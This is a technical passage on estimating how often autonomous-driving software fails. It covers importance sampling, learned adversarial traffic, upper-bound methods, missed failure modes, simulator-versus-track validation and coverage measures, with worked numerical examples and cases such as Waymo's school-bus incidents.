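Importance sampling recovers the road rate from a guided search. The tester draws runs from an altered distribution, q, in which dangerous disturbances are common, and compensates by counting each failure as only a fraction of a failure. Let p(x) be the probability of run x under the disturbance model, and let f(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is

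P = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The expression on the right is an average over runs drawn from q, so n such runs give an estimate of it:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The weight w is the product of p(aₜ | sₜ) / q(aₜ | sₜ) over all steps of the run. The driving software responds to a disturbance in the same way under p and q, so its behaviour cancels out of the ratio and the software can remain a black box.

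Suppose that another driver cuts in sharply in one run out of 10,000, and that the car crashes in 1% of these cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is one in a million. A tester who makes the sharp cut-in happen in half of all runs gives each of those runs a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs there are about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The weighted crashes total 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02, and dividing by 20,000 gives the true rate of one in a million. The estimate has a relative standard error of 10%, and random testing would need 100 million runs to match it.

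The precision depends on the variance of the estimate:

variance = (1/n) × (Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x) − P²)

A failing run adds a lot to this sum if q makes it rarer than it is on the road. In the small intersection test described earlier, the car's sensor takes 23 measurements per run. If q gives the error in every measurement half its natural density, the run's weight is 2²³, or about 8.4 million, and one such failure would dominate the estimate.

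The estimate is correct on average only if q assigns some probability to every failing run that can occur under p. Lipkis and Agogino ensure this by drawing from the natural distribution 5% of the time at each step. The rest of the time, they shift the disturbance towards the one that a trained AST program would choose. The 5% draws also limit the weight to 20 per step, although over ten steps the limit is 20¹⁰, about ten trillion.

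One test of the method used an aircraft that drifts in gusts as it approaches a runway. The aircraft doesn't correct its course, so the true probability of missing the runway can be calculated, and it is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training runs and ten million test runs, the method's estimate was 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³. The estimate is 19% too low, but the difference is well within the standard error. Random testing would need about 2.5 trillion runs, on average, to produce one failure.

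### The ideal sampler

The variance would be zero if every run drawn from q failed and had the same weight. A sampler with this property exists, and it depends on the failure probability of each state, F(s). If a disturbance a leads from state s to state s′, then

F(s) = Σ p(a | s) F(s′)

because a run that fails from s must pass through one of the next states and fail from there. Dividing each term of the sum by F(s) gives numbers that add up to one. These are the ideal sampler's probabilities:

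q*(a | s) = p(a | s) × F(s′) / F(s)

The weight of a step is p/q*, which equals F(s)/F(s′). Over a whole run, the weights multiply to

F(s₀)/F(s₁) × F(s₁)/F(s₂) × … × F(s_T−1)/F(s_T) = F(s₀)/F(s_T)

The intermediate terms cancel, and F is 1 at the failure where the run ends, so the run's weight is F(s₀). This is the failure probability that the tester wants to know, so a single run would be enough to find it.

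A chain with two steps shows how this works. In the first step, another car cuts in, a pedestrian steps out, or nothing happens. The car under test crashes if the vehicle that cut in then brakes hard, or if the camera then misses the pedestrian:

| | Cut-in, then hard braking | Pedestrian, then missed detection |
|---|---|---|
| Natural probability of the first event | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Natural probability of the event that follows | 0.004 | 0.003 |
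| Failures per million runs | 4 | 6 |
| Ideal probability of the first event | 40% | 60% |
| Ideal probability of the event that follows | 100% | 100% |
| Weight of the run | (0.001/0.4) × (0.004/1) = 0.00001 | (0.002/0.6) × (0.003/1) = 0.00001 |

The total rate is ten per million, or 0.00001, and every run has exactly this weight. The ideal sampler also produces the two kinds of failure in their true proportions, so it reproduces the failure distribution, which DiFS tries to imitate. (DiFS can't simply supply the weights, because a diffusion model doesn't readily give the probability of each sequence that it generates.)

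Building the ideal sampler requires already knowing the answer, but even a rough predictor greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose the predictor gives a failure probability of 0.001 after a pedestrian steps out, a third of the true value, and gets everything else right. The sampler then chooses the cut-in two thirds of the time and the pedestrian one third. The weights are 6 per million for the cut-in and 18 per million for the pedestrian, so the average is still (2/3) × 6 + (1/3) × 18 = 10 per million. For a relative standard error of 10%, the tester needs 32 runs, compared with ten million in random testing.

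### Which learned scores fit the formula

ReMAV's score can't replace F. An ideal ReMAV score R is the logarithm of how many times more often the vehicle makes a decision than its imitator does, and it contains no information about what happens afterwards. A tester could still multiply each probability by e⁻ᴿ, so that low-scoring situations came up more often. Suppose the chain also included a harmless situation, driving close to the kerb, which occurred in 1% of runs and scored −4.6, and everything else scored zero, as it would if the imitator had copied it perfectly. The sampler would then spend half of its runs near the kerb, and both dangerous situations would be half as common as on the road. The estimate would still be correct on average, but it would take twice as many runs as random testing.

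Another obstacle is that Sharif and Marijan don't say how often their image noise and action noise occur on the road, so a tester has no p(x) from which to compute the weights.

The formula needs an estimate of the failure probability itself. The estimate can be off by a constant factor without harm, because the factor cancels when the sampler's probabilities at each step are scaled to add up to one. But the error in danger scores trained on unbalanced data varies between situations, because a score can't exceed 1. In the earlier example, one situation was about nine times as dangerous as another, but its score was less than twice as high. Using the raw scores would require more runs, but the weights would keep the estimated failure rate correct on average.

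Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor scores only the starting conditions, and everything that follows is random. This changes the formula so that the variance is lowest when the sampler multiplies p by the square root of the failure probability. If the tester controlled only the first step of the chain, the best sampler would need about 30,000 runs for a 10% error, still over 300 times fewer than random testing.

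The sampler can also be learned directly. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a sampler that chooses disturbances based on the current state, to match a softened version of the ideal distribution as closely as possible. On four simulated systems, this method gave more accurate estimates than random testing and older kinds of importance sampling.

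*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) instead fits a surrogate, a learned approximation of the simulator that takes less compute to run, and uses it to choose the tests. For systems with two inputs, it works on a grid of 500 by 500 points. A similar grid over the 92 sensor errors of the intersection test would have too many points to compute, so a sampler for driving usually has to make its choices step by step.

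### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues applied this to whole drives in traffic. Their simulated vehicles normally follow probabilities taken from recordings of human drivers. At selected moments, one vehicle becomes much more likely to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Every other vehicle still drives naturally, so it contributes a factor of 1 to the weight. If all vehicles behaved abnormally at every step, the weights would vary so much that the estimate would be useless.

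The team uses a measure called criticality to choose the moment and the vehicle. For each nearby vehicle, they multiply how often human drivers make each possible manoeuvre by the chance that it leads to a crash, then add up the results. This is the formula for F(s), but with estimated crash probabilities and a horizon of about one second. A neural network then sets the probability of the dangerous manoeuvre, between 0.1% and 99.9%.

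The network's reward is derived from the variance. It is zero for a run without a crash. For a run with a crash, it is minus the product of two weights, one under the sampler being trained and one under the sampler that produced the run. The average reward is therefore minus the sum in the variance formula, so the most precise sampler has the highest average reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because almost every step is irrelevant. If the nearest vehicle is 100 m away, nothing it does in the next tenth of a second changes the chance of a crash. Training would still reinforce or discourage its action according to what happened later, which adds noise. Dense reinforcement learning drops the uncritical steps and joins the critical ones together. In a simpler task, in which the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps, and the network learned the task.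 Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on it. Feng and colleagues prove that dropping truly uncritical steps leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. If the noise is about equally strong in all steps, its variance also falls by 99.3%.

The reward also lets a sampler avoid the penalty for a certain kind of crash by no longer producing it. When the network learned from its own runs, it produced crashes more often but underestimated their true rate. All training runs therefore came from a fixed sampler that chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time, so crashes that the network avoided still appeared in its training data.

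The following numbers of tests give a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%:

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

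On the tracks, a real car running Autoware responded to simulated traffic. Thousands of laps would have been too many for a university team, so it used simplified models of human driving in these tests. The speed-up of about a thousand is therefore a better guide to testing in realistic traffic than the headline figure of 100,000. The table also leaves out the training, which ran on 500 processor cores. A tester can reuse the trained traffic for several vehicles, though, since it also made testing about a thousand times faster for a second driving program that it had not trained against.

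### The Behavioral Safety Assessment

The same group has since built a complete assessment around this kind of traffic, which it calls a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment. Liu and colleagues published a first version in 2025 and an expanded one in two parts in October 2026. The assessment consists of two tests:

- **The Behavioral Competency Test** checks 14 skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. It draws more cases from high-risk situations than from low-risk ones, and runs each case three times. A single collision fails the skill.
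- **The Driving Intelligence Test** estimates the crash rate over whole trips in simulated traffic, using importance sampling.

To estimate the crash rate, Liu and colleagues use a sampler from the group's 2021 work, which computes its probabilities directly from criticality without a trained network. It mixes these with the natural probabilities so that manoeuvres with zero criticality can still occur. Because the driving software is a black box, they take the crash probabilities from a model of human drivers. The sampler is therefore most efficient for software that fails where people fail. A crash that no human driver would have stays about as rare in the test as on the road.

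In simulation, Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. (The 2025 version by Liu and colleagues gives six in its summary and eight in its introduction.) It handled cut-ins, traffic lights and pedestrians at crosswalks without a collision. The eight failed skills had these collision rates:

| Skill | Cases with a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 78.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle entering the lane | 71.2% |
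| Another vehicle turning left | 55.6% |
| Vehicle merging into a roundabout | 45.9% |
| Turning right | 32.4% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 6.7% |
| Another vehicle turning right | 2.8% |
| Unprotected left turn | 2.6% |

These percentages are not road rates, because the test deliberately selects difficult cases and doesn't reweight them. The road rate mentioned at the start, three crashes per thousand miles, comes from the Driving Intelligence Test, in which Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town in 936 hours. That rate counts crashes regardless of fault, and several happened because Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout and did not yield when another vehicle pushed in.

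The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 on a track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five for each of two skills. Even if the cases had been a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues present the track test only as a demonstration that the method works with real cars.

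A pass on a skill also depends on Liu and colleagues' assumption that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, with "similar" defined more narrowly for riskier cases. Autoware's faults cast doubt on this. The bug that made it stop in a roundabout appeared only when another vehicle was in one particular position relative to it. With such a bug, a vehicle can easily pass two similar test cases and still fail a case between them.

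The crash rate excludes crashes caused by faulty perception, because the team gave Autoware the true positions of all other vehicles. The test covers only daytime driving in good weather on roads with a 30 mph limit. Liu and colleagues say that simulating realistic human behaviour over long periods remains difficult. The weights can't correct for errors in the natural probabilities.

### A small error bar around the wrong number

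The earlier chain has two kinds of failure, four per million after a cut-in and six per million after a pedestrian steps out. In this example, the search has found only the cut-in failure. The sampler chooses the cut-in in half of the runs, makes the other vehicle brake hard in half of those, and never chooses the pedestrian. A quarter of the runs crash, and each crash has a weight of 16 per million. After 10,000 runs, the estimate is 4.00 per million with a standard error of 0.07.

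The true rate is ten per million. The estimate is based on 2,500 crashes and has an error bar below 2%, but the error bar measures only the variation among runs that the sampler can produce.

Including the natural distribution, as Lipkis and Agogino do, makes the estimate correct on average, but a tester usually runs only one test, and its estimate can still be far off. Suppose that the other half of the runs follow natural traffic, including pedestrians. Then 10,000 runs have only a 3% chance of containing a pedestrian crash. If one occurs, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 200 per million. So 97% of such tests would give an estimate of about four per million, and the rest would give at least twenty times the true rate of ten per million.

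The missed failures can even be more common than the ones found. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can happen when a single, normally distributed disturbance causes failures at both extremes. For example, suppose a run fails if the disturbance is at least four standard deviations above average or at least two below. A sampler centred on the upper failures will almost certainly give a failure rate of about 32 per million, with no sign of an error. The true rate is 2.3%, about 700 times higher. A few hundred random runs would reveal an error this large, but not a similar one where both rates are tiny.

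Existing methods can underestimate how often failures occur. Arief and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a sampler to the runs closest to failure, on a problem with two separate groups of failures. The simplest version found only one group, and its estimate was about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error was usually below 5%. A version that could represent both groups did well, but a tester who doesn't know how many groups exist can't know which version to use. Splitting, which copies the runs closest to failure and continues from the copies, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low on the same problem.

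Incomplete training causes the same error. Lipkis and Agogino report that partly trained AST programs consistently led to underestimates. An estimate from a learned sampler is therefore safer to read as a lower limit unless there is separate evidence that the search has found all the important kinds of failure.

### An upper bound instead

Arief and colleagues propose Deep-PrAE, a method that aims to give an upper bound on the true failure rate. It counts every disturbance as a failure until a test has shown it to be safe, so unexplored regions raise the estimate instead of being left out.

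Testing every disturbance is impossible, so the method needs a rule for extending one safe run to others. It assumes that if a disturbance causes a failure, a disturbance that is at least as extreme in every respect also causes one. Suppose that the car avoids a crash when the vehicle ahead brakes at 4 m/s² and the measured gap is 2 m too long. Under this assumption, it is also safe for any gentler braking combined with any smaller error of the same kind. Braking at 3 m/s² with an error of 3 m remains unproven, so it counts as a failure. The procedure has four steps:

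1. Collect safe and failing runs with any search method.
2. Train a neural network to separate them.
3. Lower the network's threshold for calling a disturbance a failure until everything it still calls safe is covered by a safe run.
4. Find the most probable points of each part of the enlarged failure set, and use importance sampling around all of them to estimate the set's total probability.

The enlarged set contains all true failures, so its probability is an upper bound on the true failure rate, apart from a sampling error that the tester can control. A poor network makes this bound looser but still valid. Counting only the disturbances certain to cause a failure gives a lower bound, and the gap between the two bounds shows how uncertain the rate remains.

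Arief and colleagues tested Deep-PrAE on a car that follows another for 60 seconds. The disturbance was a series of 15 random accelerations by the lead car, and the following car used the Intelligent Driver Model. Random testing found no crashes in 10,000 runs. A boundary drawn from the safe runs alone was jagged, with 5,644 points to sample around. The network produced a smoother boundary with 42 points and gave a tighter bound on the crash rate. The team reports that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, can show whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million, which would take 3.7 months with random testing.

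The guarantee depends on the rule about extreme disturbances, which ordinary traffic can easily break. A pedestrian who walks into the road at 1 m/s may be hit, while one who runs at 3 m/s reaches the other side in time. If the tester counts higher speed as more extreme, they would wrongly conclude from the fast pedestrian's safe crossing that the slow pedestrian is safe too, and the upper bound could be too low. Arief and colleagues say even their car-following test only nearly satisfies the rule. For other problems, they suggest training a network to transform the disturbances so that they follow the rule, but they haven't shown how to guarantee this.

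Deep-PrAE also assumes that disturbances follow a bell curve, although the team expects it to extend to mixtures of bell curves and other distributions without heavy tails. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) still builds on the same combination of a learned failure set and its most probable points.

A tester who can't justify these assumptions can get an upper bound on the failure rate from random testing, which Lipkis and Agogino recommend as an independent check even if it produces no failures. By the rule of three, 300,000 random runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is at most ten per million runs.

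## Finding what the search has missed

The error bar of an estimated failure rate doesn't show whether the search has missed a kind of failure. A tester can't list the missed failures, but can check for five common reasons for missing them.

### Disturbances and road users left out of the test

A search can find only failures that the tester's set-up can produce. *STADS* (2018), a study that treats software testing as the discovery of unknown species, compares this limit to a net that can't trap animals smaller than its mesh.

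The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes a recent case in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The taxi's software sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. There was no crash.

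A simulation that leaves out the remote assistant, or assumes the assistant is always right, can't produce this failure however many times it is run. A search whose failure set includes only collisions would also miss it, because the taxi hit nobody.

A tester can check for this gap by trying to reproduce reported road incidents, including those of other companies, in the simulator. If the available disturbances can't recreate an incident, the gap exists. For example, practitioners in *From Research to Practice* have seen driving software miss pedestrians partly or entirely because of the colour of their clothes, such as when the clothes blend into the background. A search that varies only how pedestrians move can't find this failure.

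This check works only for dangers that someone has already encountered. The safety standard SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and is meant to reduce the number that are both unknown and hazardous. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard gives no figures for how many hazardous scenarios may remain or how probable they may be, but suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

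### States that the score gets wrong

A learned score is least reliable in states unlike its training data, and a search that follows the score may never visit them. A score that measures uncertainty or unusual driving may also miss failures, because a vehicle that has misread the scene may drive as if nothing were wrong. In a track test described below, a car hit a pedestrian dummy after its software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Meanwhile, the software was planning for a road without a pedestrian, so its decisions may not have looked unusual.

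A failure that starts from a low-scoring state is a sign that the search has missed something. To look for such failures, the tester has to run low-scoring states as well as high-scoring ones. Suppose that the highest-scoring 1% of states lead to failure once in 100 times, and the other 99% once in 10,000 times. Among a million states, the high-scoring ones lead to 100 failures on average and the rest lead to 99. A search confined to the top 1% would miss about half of the failures, even though the score ranks states very well.

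The check takes 10,000 runs on average to find one failure among the low-scoring states, so it makes sense to start with the kinds of situation that are rare in the training data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which deals with machine learning in general, proposes a measure that estimates how often a system will meet kinds of situation for which it has fewer than a set number of examples, such as 20.

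A second score can catch some confident mistakes if it draws on different information. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, studied Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA that writes a short explanation of its next manoeuvre and then plans a path. They examined 150 explanations by hand and found 50 unreliable, often because the explanation relied on something that wasn't there, such as a vehicle directly ahead. For the other 100, they checked whether the path matched the explanation:

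| | Paths | Unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| Path matches the explanation | 74 | 2 |
| Path does not match | 26 | 7 |

Mismatches accounted for seven of the nine unsafe paths. In a second set, which the team picked from hazardous scenes, they accounted for 10 of 15. Both figures depend on human judgement of what counts as a mismatch. Yu and colleagues also built automatic monitors, the best of which flagged most of the unsafe mismatches but raised many false alarms. No such monitor can catch the remaining cases, in which the explanation was reasonable and the path matched it but was still unsafe.

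### The same failure mode again and again

Mode collapse occurs when a search keeps returning variations of one failure and misses the other kinds. A very high failure rate can be a warning sign. On the simulated lunar lander, 91% of AST's runs failed, but they covered only 3% of the true variety of failures. Another sign is that the last few seconds before each collision look alike.

The simplest check is to restart the search with different random seeds, but the restarts can keep finding the same failure mode. If each restart has a 90% chance of ending in one mode, five restarts will all end there 59% of the time. A stronger check is to remove the known mode from the failure set and search again, as Corso, Du and colleagues did with blameless collisions. Their bonus for dissimilar trajectories has a similar effect, but the tester doesn't have to define the known mode.

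### Software updates

A score trained on one version of the driving software may be wrong for the next. Waymo's recall over school buses, which came before the incident in Austin, shows that an update can create a new failure. The company explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles when a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. The company installed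 a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The case shows that a change to one component can make an unchanged feature dangerous. Because the behaviour was new, a score trained on the previous version would have had no examples of it, and rerunning old failures would not have revealed it. Waymo doesn't describe its testing in the file, so the case isn't evidence that a learned score failed.

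The fix may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry into the fix in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing it. The January incident in Austin also came after the fix, but in that case the car stopped correctly and a person then gave it a wrong answer. Both faults end with a car passing a stopped school bus, so a tester who groups failures by outcome could mistake them for a single fault.

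If high-scoring states lead to failure less often after an update, that suggests the score is out of date, although the software may simply have improved. To find out which, the tester can run the same random and low-scoring states on both versions and look for states that lead to failure only in the new version. *From Research to Practice* describes CoCoMagic, a tool that searches directly for realistic scenarios in which two versions of the software differ most in how they break rules about expected behaviour. Practitioners thought it would fit how they test new versions.

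### The simulator and the road

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how well simulated results carry over to a test track. They built a detailed simulation of a track in California and tested a car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The team varied when the pedestrian started, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

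In simulation, 2% of 1,294 test cases were unsafe. The team then repeated seven cases on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy:

| Result in simulation | Test cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five unsafe runs in the first row was the collision with the dummy. Simulated failures can also happen in reality, but eight runs are too few to establish how often. Even if the runs were independent, the true share of unsafe runs could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths.

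The last two rows matter more for missed failures. Of the 1,294 simulated cases, about 26 were unsafe and 1,268 were safe. If five eighths of the unsafe cases are also unsafe on the track, there are 16 real failures among them. If just 1% of the safe cases are unsafe on the track, there are 13 more, and the simulation would have missed nearly half of all the real failures. Five clearly safe runs without a problem can't rule this out, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Testing only the simulated failures on the track shows which of them are false alarms, but it can't reveal failures that the simulator missed.

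Results also varied between runs of the same case. In the one unsafe run from the second row, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. In five track runs of another case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m.

Some of the variation on the track arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand. To separate this from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timing from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They compared the car's paths using a measure that equals 1 when two paths are a metre apart throughout. It averaged 0.9 to 1.4 between the track and the simulations, and 0.2 to 0.4 among simulations of the same run. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. Replaying a recorded drive to see whether the simulated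 car does the same thing is a useful check for any simulator.

The team also used the recordings to trace the causes of the six unsafe runs. They attributed one to perception, one to a wrong prediction that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and four to planning, in which Apollo switched back and forth between yielding and overtaking.

Track tests are slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. The equipment also limits what can be tested. The simulation had found other unsafe cases, in which the pedestrian started late, but these were harder to reproduce on the track.

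A second simulator is a cheaper check than a track test. The backward algorithm, for example, uses one to reject false collisions. But agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence than a track test because both may contain the same simplification.

### What coverage measures leave out

Coverage measures indicate how much of the possible driving the tests have reached. The most direct kind counts combinations of scenario parameters, such as speeds, distances and weather, but there are quickly too many to manage. The small intersection test described at the beginning has 92 sensor errors per run. Even if each error could only be left or right, there would be about 5 × 10²⁷ combinations.

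Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every combination of values for each pair of parameters. With 92 two-valued errors, this takes ten well-chosen runs. Those runs reach 100% pair coverage, but they will probably miss a crash that requires ten particular errors to point left, because only one in every 1,024 combinations meets that condition. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites the criticism that such methods lack a systematic way to determine how much coverage is meaningful.

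Another approach is to count starting situations. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a program that records how often it has generated each situation at an intersection and is designed to test all of them about equally often. The count leaves out what happens during the run, because a "situation" is only the starting arrangement. It also gives common and very rare situations the same weight.

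The tester also has to choose lower and upper limits for each parameter. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) uses the smallest and largest values in the test suite. If the heaviest rain in the suite is a drizzle, the measure won't show a downpour as a gap. The paper acknowledges this and suggests using limits that don't depend on the tests, such as the range of conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate.

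Parameters describe the scenario the tester specified, which may differ from what the vehicle encounters. For example, a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry adds nothing to the test if the car never senses them. PhysCov, which *SCOUT* (2025) summarises, therefore combines sensor readings with the vehicle's dynamics to estimate which region around the vehicle could affect it during a test drive. A measure based on physical space can still miss differences in how the car should respond to objects. A stopped school bus and a parked lorry may take up the same space, but the car has to wait only for the bus. *SCOUT* also notes that such measures often depend on a particular simulator or an explicit model of the surroundings, which makes them hard to use elsewhere.

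Counting failure modes comes closest to what a developer needs, but the count depends on how the tester groups the failures. Grouping by outcome would merge Waymo's two school-bus faults, and grouping sensor errors by principal components can merge two faults that the same error triggers. Grouping by cause would be better, but causes are hard to trace. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* that each part of the driving software may run hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario, and every output affects what the sensors receive next. The total number of failure modes is also unknown, so a tester who has found ten can't tell how many remain.

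### Estimating the share of unseen failure modes

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, addresses this problem. It estimates the chance that the next failure will belong to a mode that the tester hasn't seen:

share of unseen modes ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of failures and f₁ is the number of modes that occur exactly once among them. If 6 of 300 failures are each the only one of their mode, the estimate is 6/300, so about 2% of further failures would belong to unseen modes.

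The estimate works because modes seen once and modes not yet seen are about equally rare. Suppose that a mode makes up a share p of all failures. The chance of seeing it exactly once among n failures is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that the first n failures miss this mode and the next one belongs to it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. For a rare mode, these two expressions are almost equal. Added up over all modes, the first gives the estimate's value on average, and the second gives the average share of failures that belong to unseen modes.

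*STADS* cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n. For 300 failures, this allows a typical error of up to 5.8 percentage points, which is too large for the bound to be much use when the estimate is 2%. A sharper approximation also uses f₂, the number of modes that occur exactly twice, and gives a standard error of about 1.1 points if f₂ is 3. The same counts give a rough lower limit on the number of unseen modes, f₁²/(2f₂) = 36/6 = 6.

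#### Why the estimate misleads after mode collapse

The formula assumes that the failures are a random sample from the failure distribution, which is not true after mode collapse. The AST search that found 25 collisions, all with a pedestrian coming too close to the car, has no mode that occurs only once. The formula therefore gives a 0% chance that the same search would next find a new kind of failure. That estimate does not cover all the failures that occur on the road. With a different reward and the same number of iterations, the search found two more kinds.

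If the tester knows the importance-sampling weights, the estimate can use them. Suppose 294 of the 300 failures have a weight of 1, and the six whose modes appeared only once have a weight of 10 because the search made them rarer than they are on the road. The estimated unseen share is then 60/354, or 17%, instead of 2%. This correction still can't account for a mode that the sampler never produces.

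Searches that learn as they go cause another problem, because their chance of finding each mode keeps changing. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and propose estimators that allow for it. *STADS* gives an example from tests of a program that reads image files. After ten minutes, the tests had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and a related formula predicted that they would reach 71.7% by 15 minutes. They reached 83.3%, because the search had adapted to its earlier results.

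#### A long tail of rare causes

The Good–Turing estimate can also show that most of the risk is still undiscovered. Suppose that 1,000 different rare events can each make the car fail, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. Together they cause a failure every 100,000 miles. A million miles of random driving would produce about ten failures, almost certainly from ten different causes. The estimate would then be 10/10, which means nearly all further failures would be of new kinds. Repairing all ten faults would lower the failure rate by only 1%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with such a long tail of rare events, it may be too expensive to discover enough of the unknown hazards to be highly confident that the car is safe.

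### Dividing the simulator budget

A tester can prepare for most of these problems by not using every run on one search. If 1,000 of 10,000 runs are random, the guided search has a tenth fewer runs and usually finds about a tenth fewer failures. If none of the random runs fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. That bound is far too loose to show that good software is safe, but the random runs would expose a gross error in the estimated rate.

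The same runs can test the score if the tester records each state's score before the run. Most random states have low scores, so any failures among them are likely to be ones the guided search would miss. These failures are also valuable new training data. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give another reason to mix methods. In their models, neither testing selected scenarios nor driving ordinary miles was better under all conditions.

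Part of the guided budget can go to a second search with a different score, for instance one trained on human labels if the first was trained on past failures. The overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of how many failure modes both have missed. Suppose the first search finds 20 modes, the second finds 15, and 10 appear in both. The second search found half of the first one's modes, so it probably finds about half of all modes, which suggests a total of 30. Together the searches found 25, so about five are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because modes that are easy for one search to find tend to be easy for the other. If both scores were trained on the same data, the searches may also miss the same modes, so the overlap can be large even when many modes are missing.

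After an update, the tester should repeat the random runs first, because an outdated score can't distort them. The tester can then use those results, along with reruns of known failures, to help retrain the score before resuming the guided search. If the new version rarely fails, the tester will also need near misses as training examples.

### What practitioners want to know

*From Research to Practice* involved 21 practitioners from one long-established car company. Four of them proposed 12 questions about testing, half of which concerned completeness, and five rated how important and urgent each question was on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the results were:

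| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| How can we argue that tests of an end-to-end system are complete? | 4.4 |
| How does the software's architecture affect testing? | 4.4 |
| How do we validate a simulator and deal with its differences from the road? | 4.2 |
| How can we reuse safety evidence after updates? | 3.8 |
| How do we handle an infinite number of possible scenarios? | 3.2 |
| Which coverage measures can we use? | 3.2 |
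| How do we cover enough rare situations? | 2.8 |

An end-to-end system uses one large learned model to turn sensor data into driving, so testers can't examine perception and planning separately. With only five raters, one person changing a rating by one point moves the average by 0.2, so small differences in the average mean little.

The practitioners repeatedly brought up the number of parameters. They said that even simple scenarios need many, and that it was often unclear which ones a study had varied or how well its method would work with more. Their company already uses subset simulation, which approaches rare failures through a series of less rare events, but they saw its difficulty with high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation. The parameters are also hard to model statistically because they depend on one another in complicated ways.

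Research offers practitioners little help with completeness. Of the 17 studies the review selected, 16 were about generating critical scenarios. The only one about completeness uses recorded drives to produce plausible variations of manoeuvres such as lane changes. Practitioners found it highly relevant, but they still did not know what level of coverage to aim for, what level they could achieve, how to measure it, or what it implies about safety.
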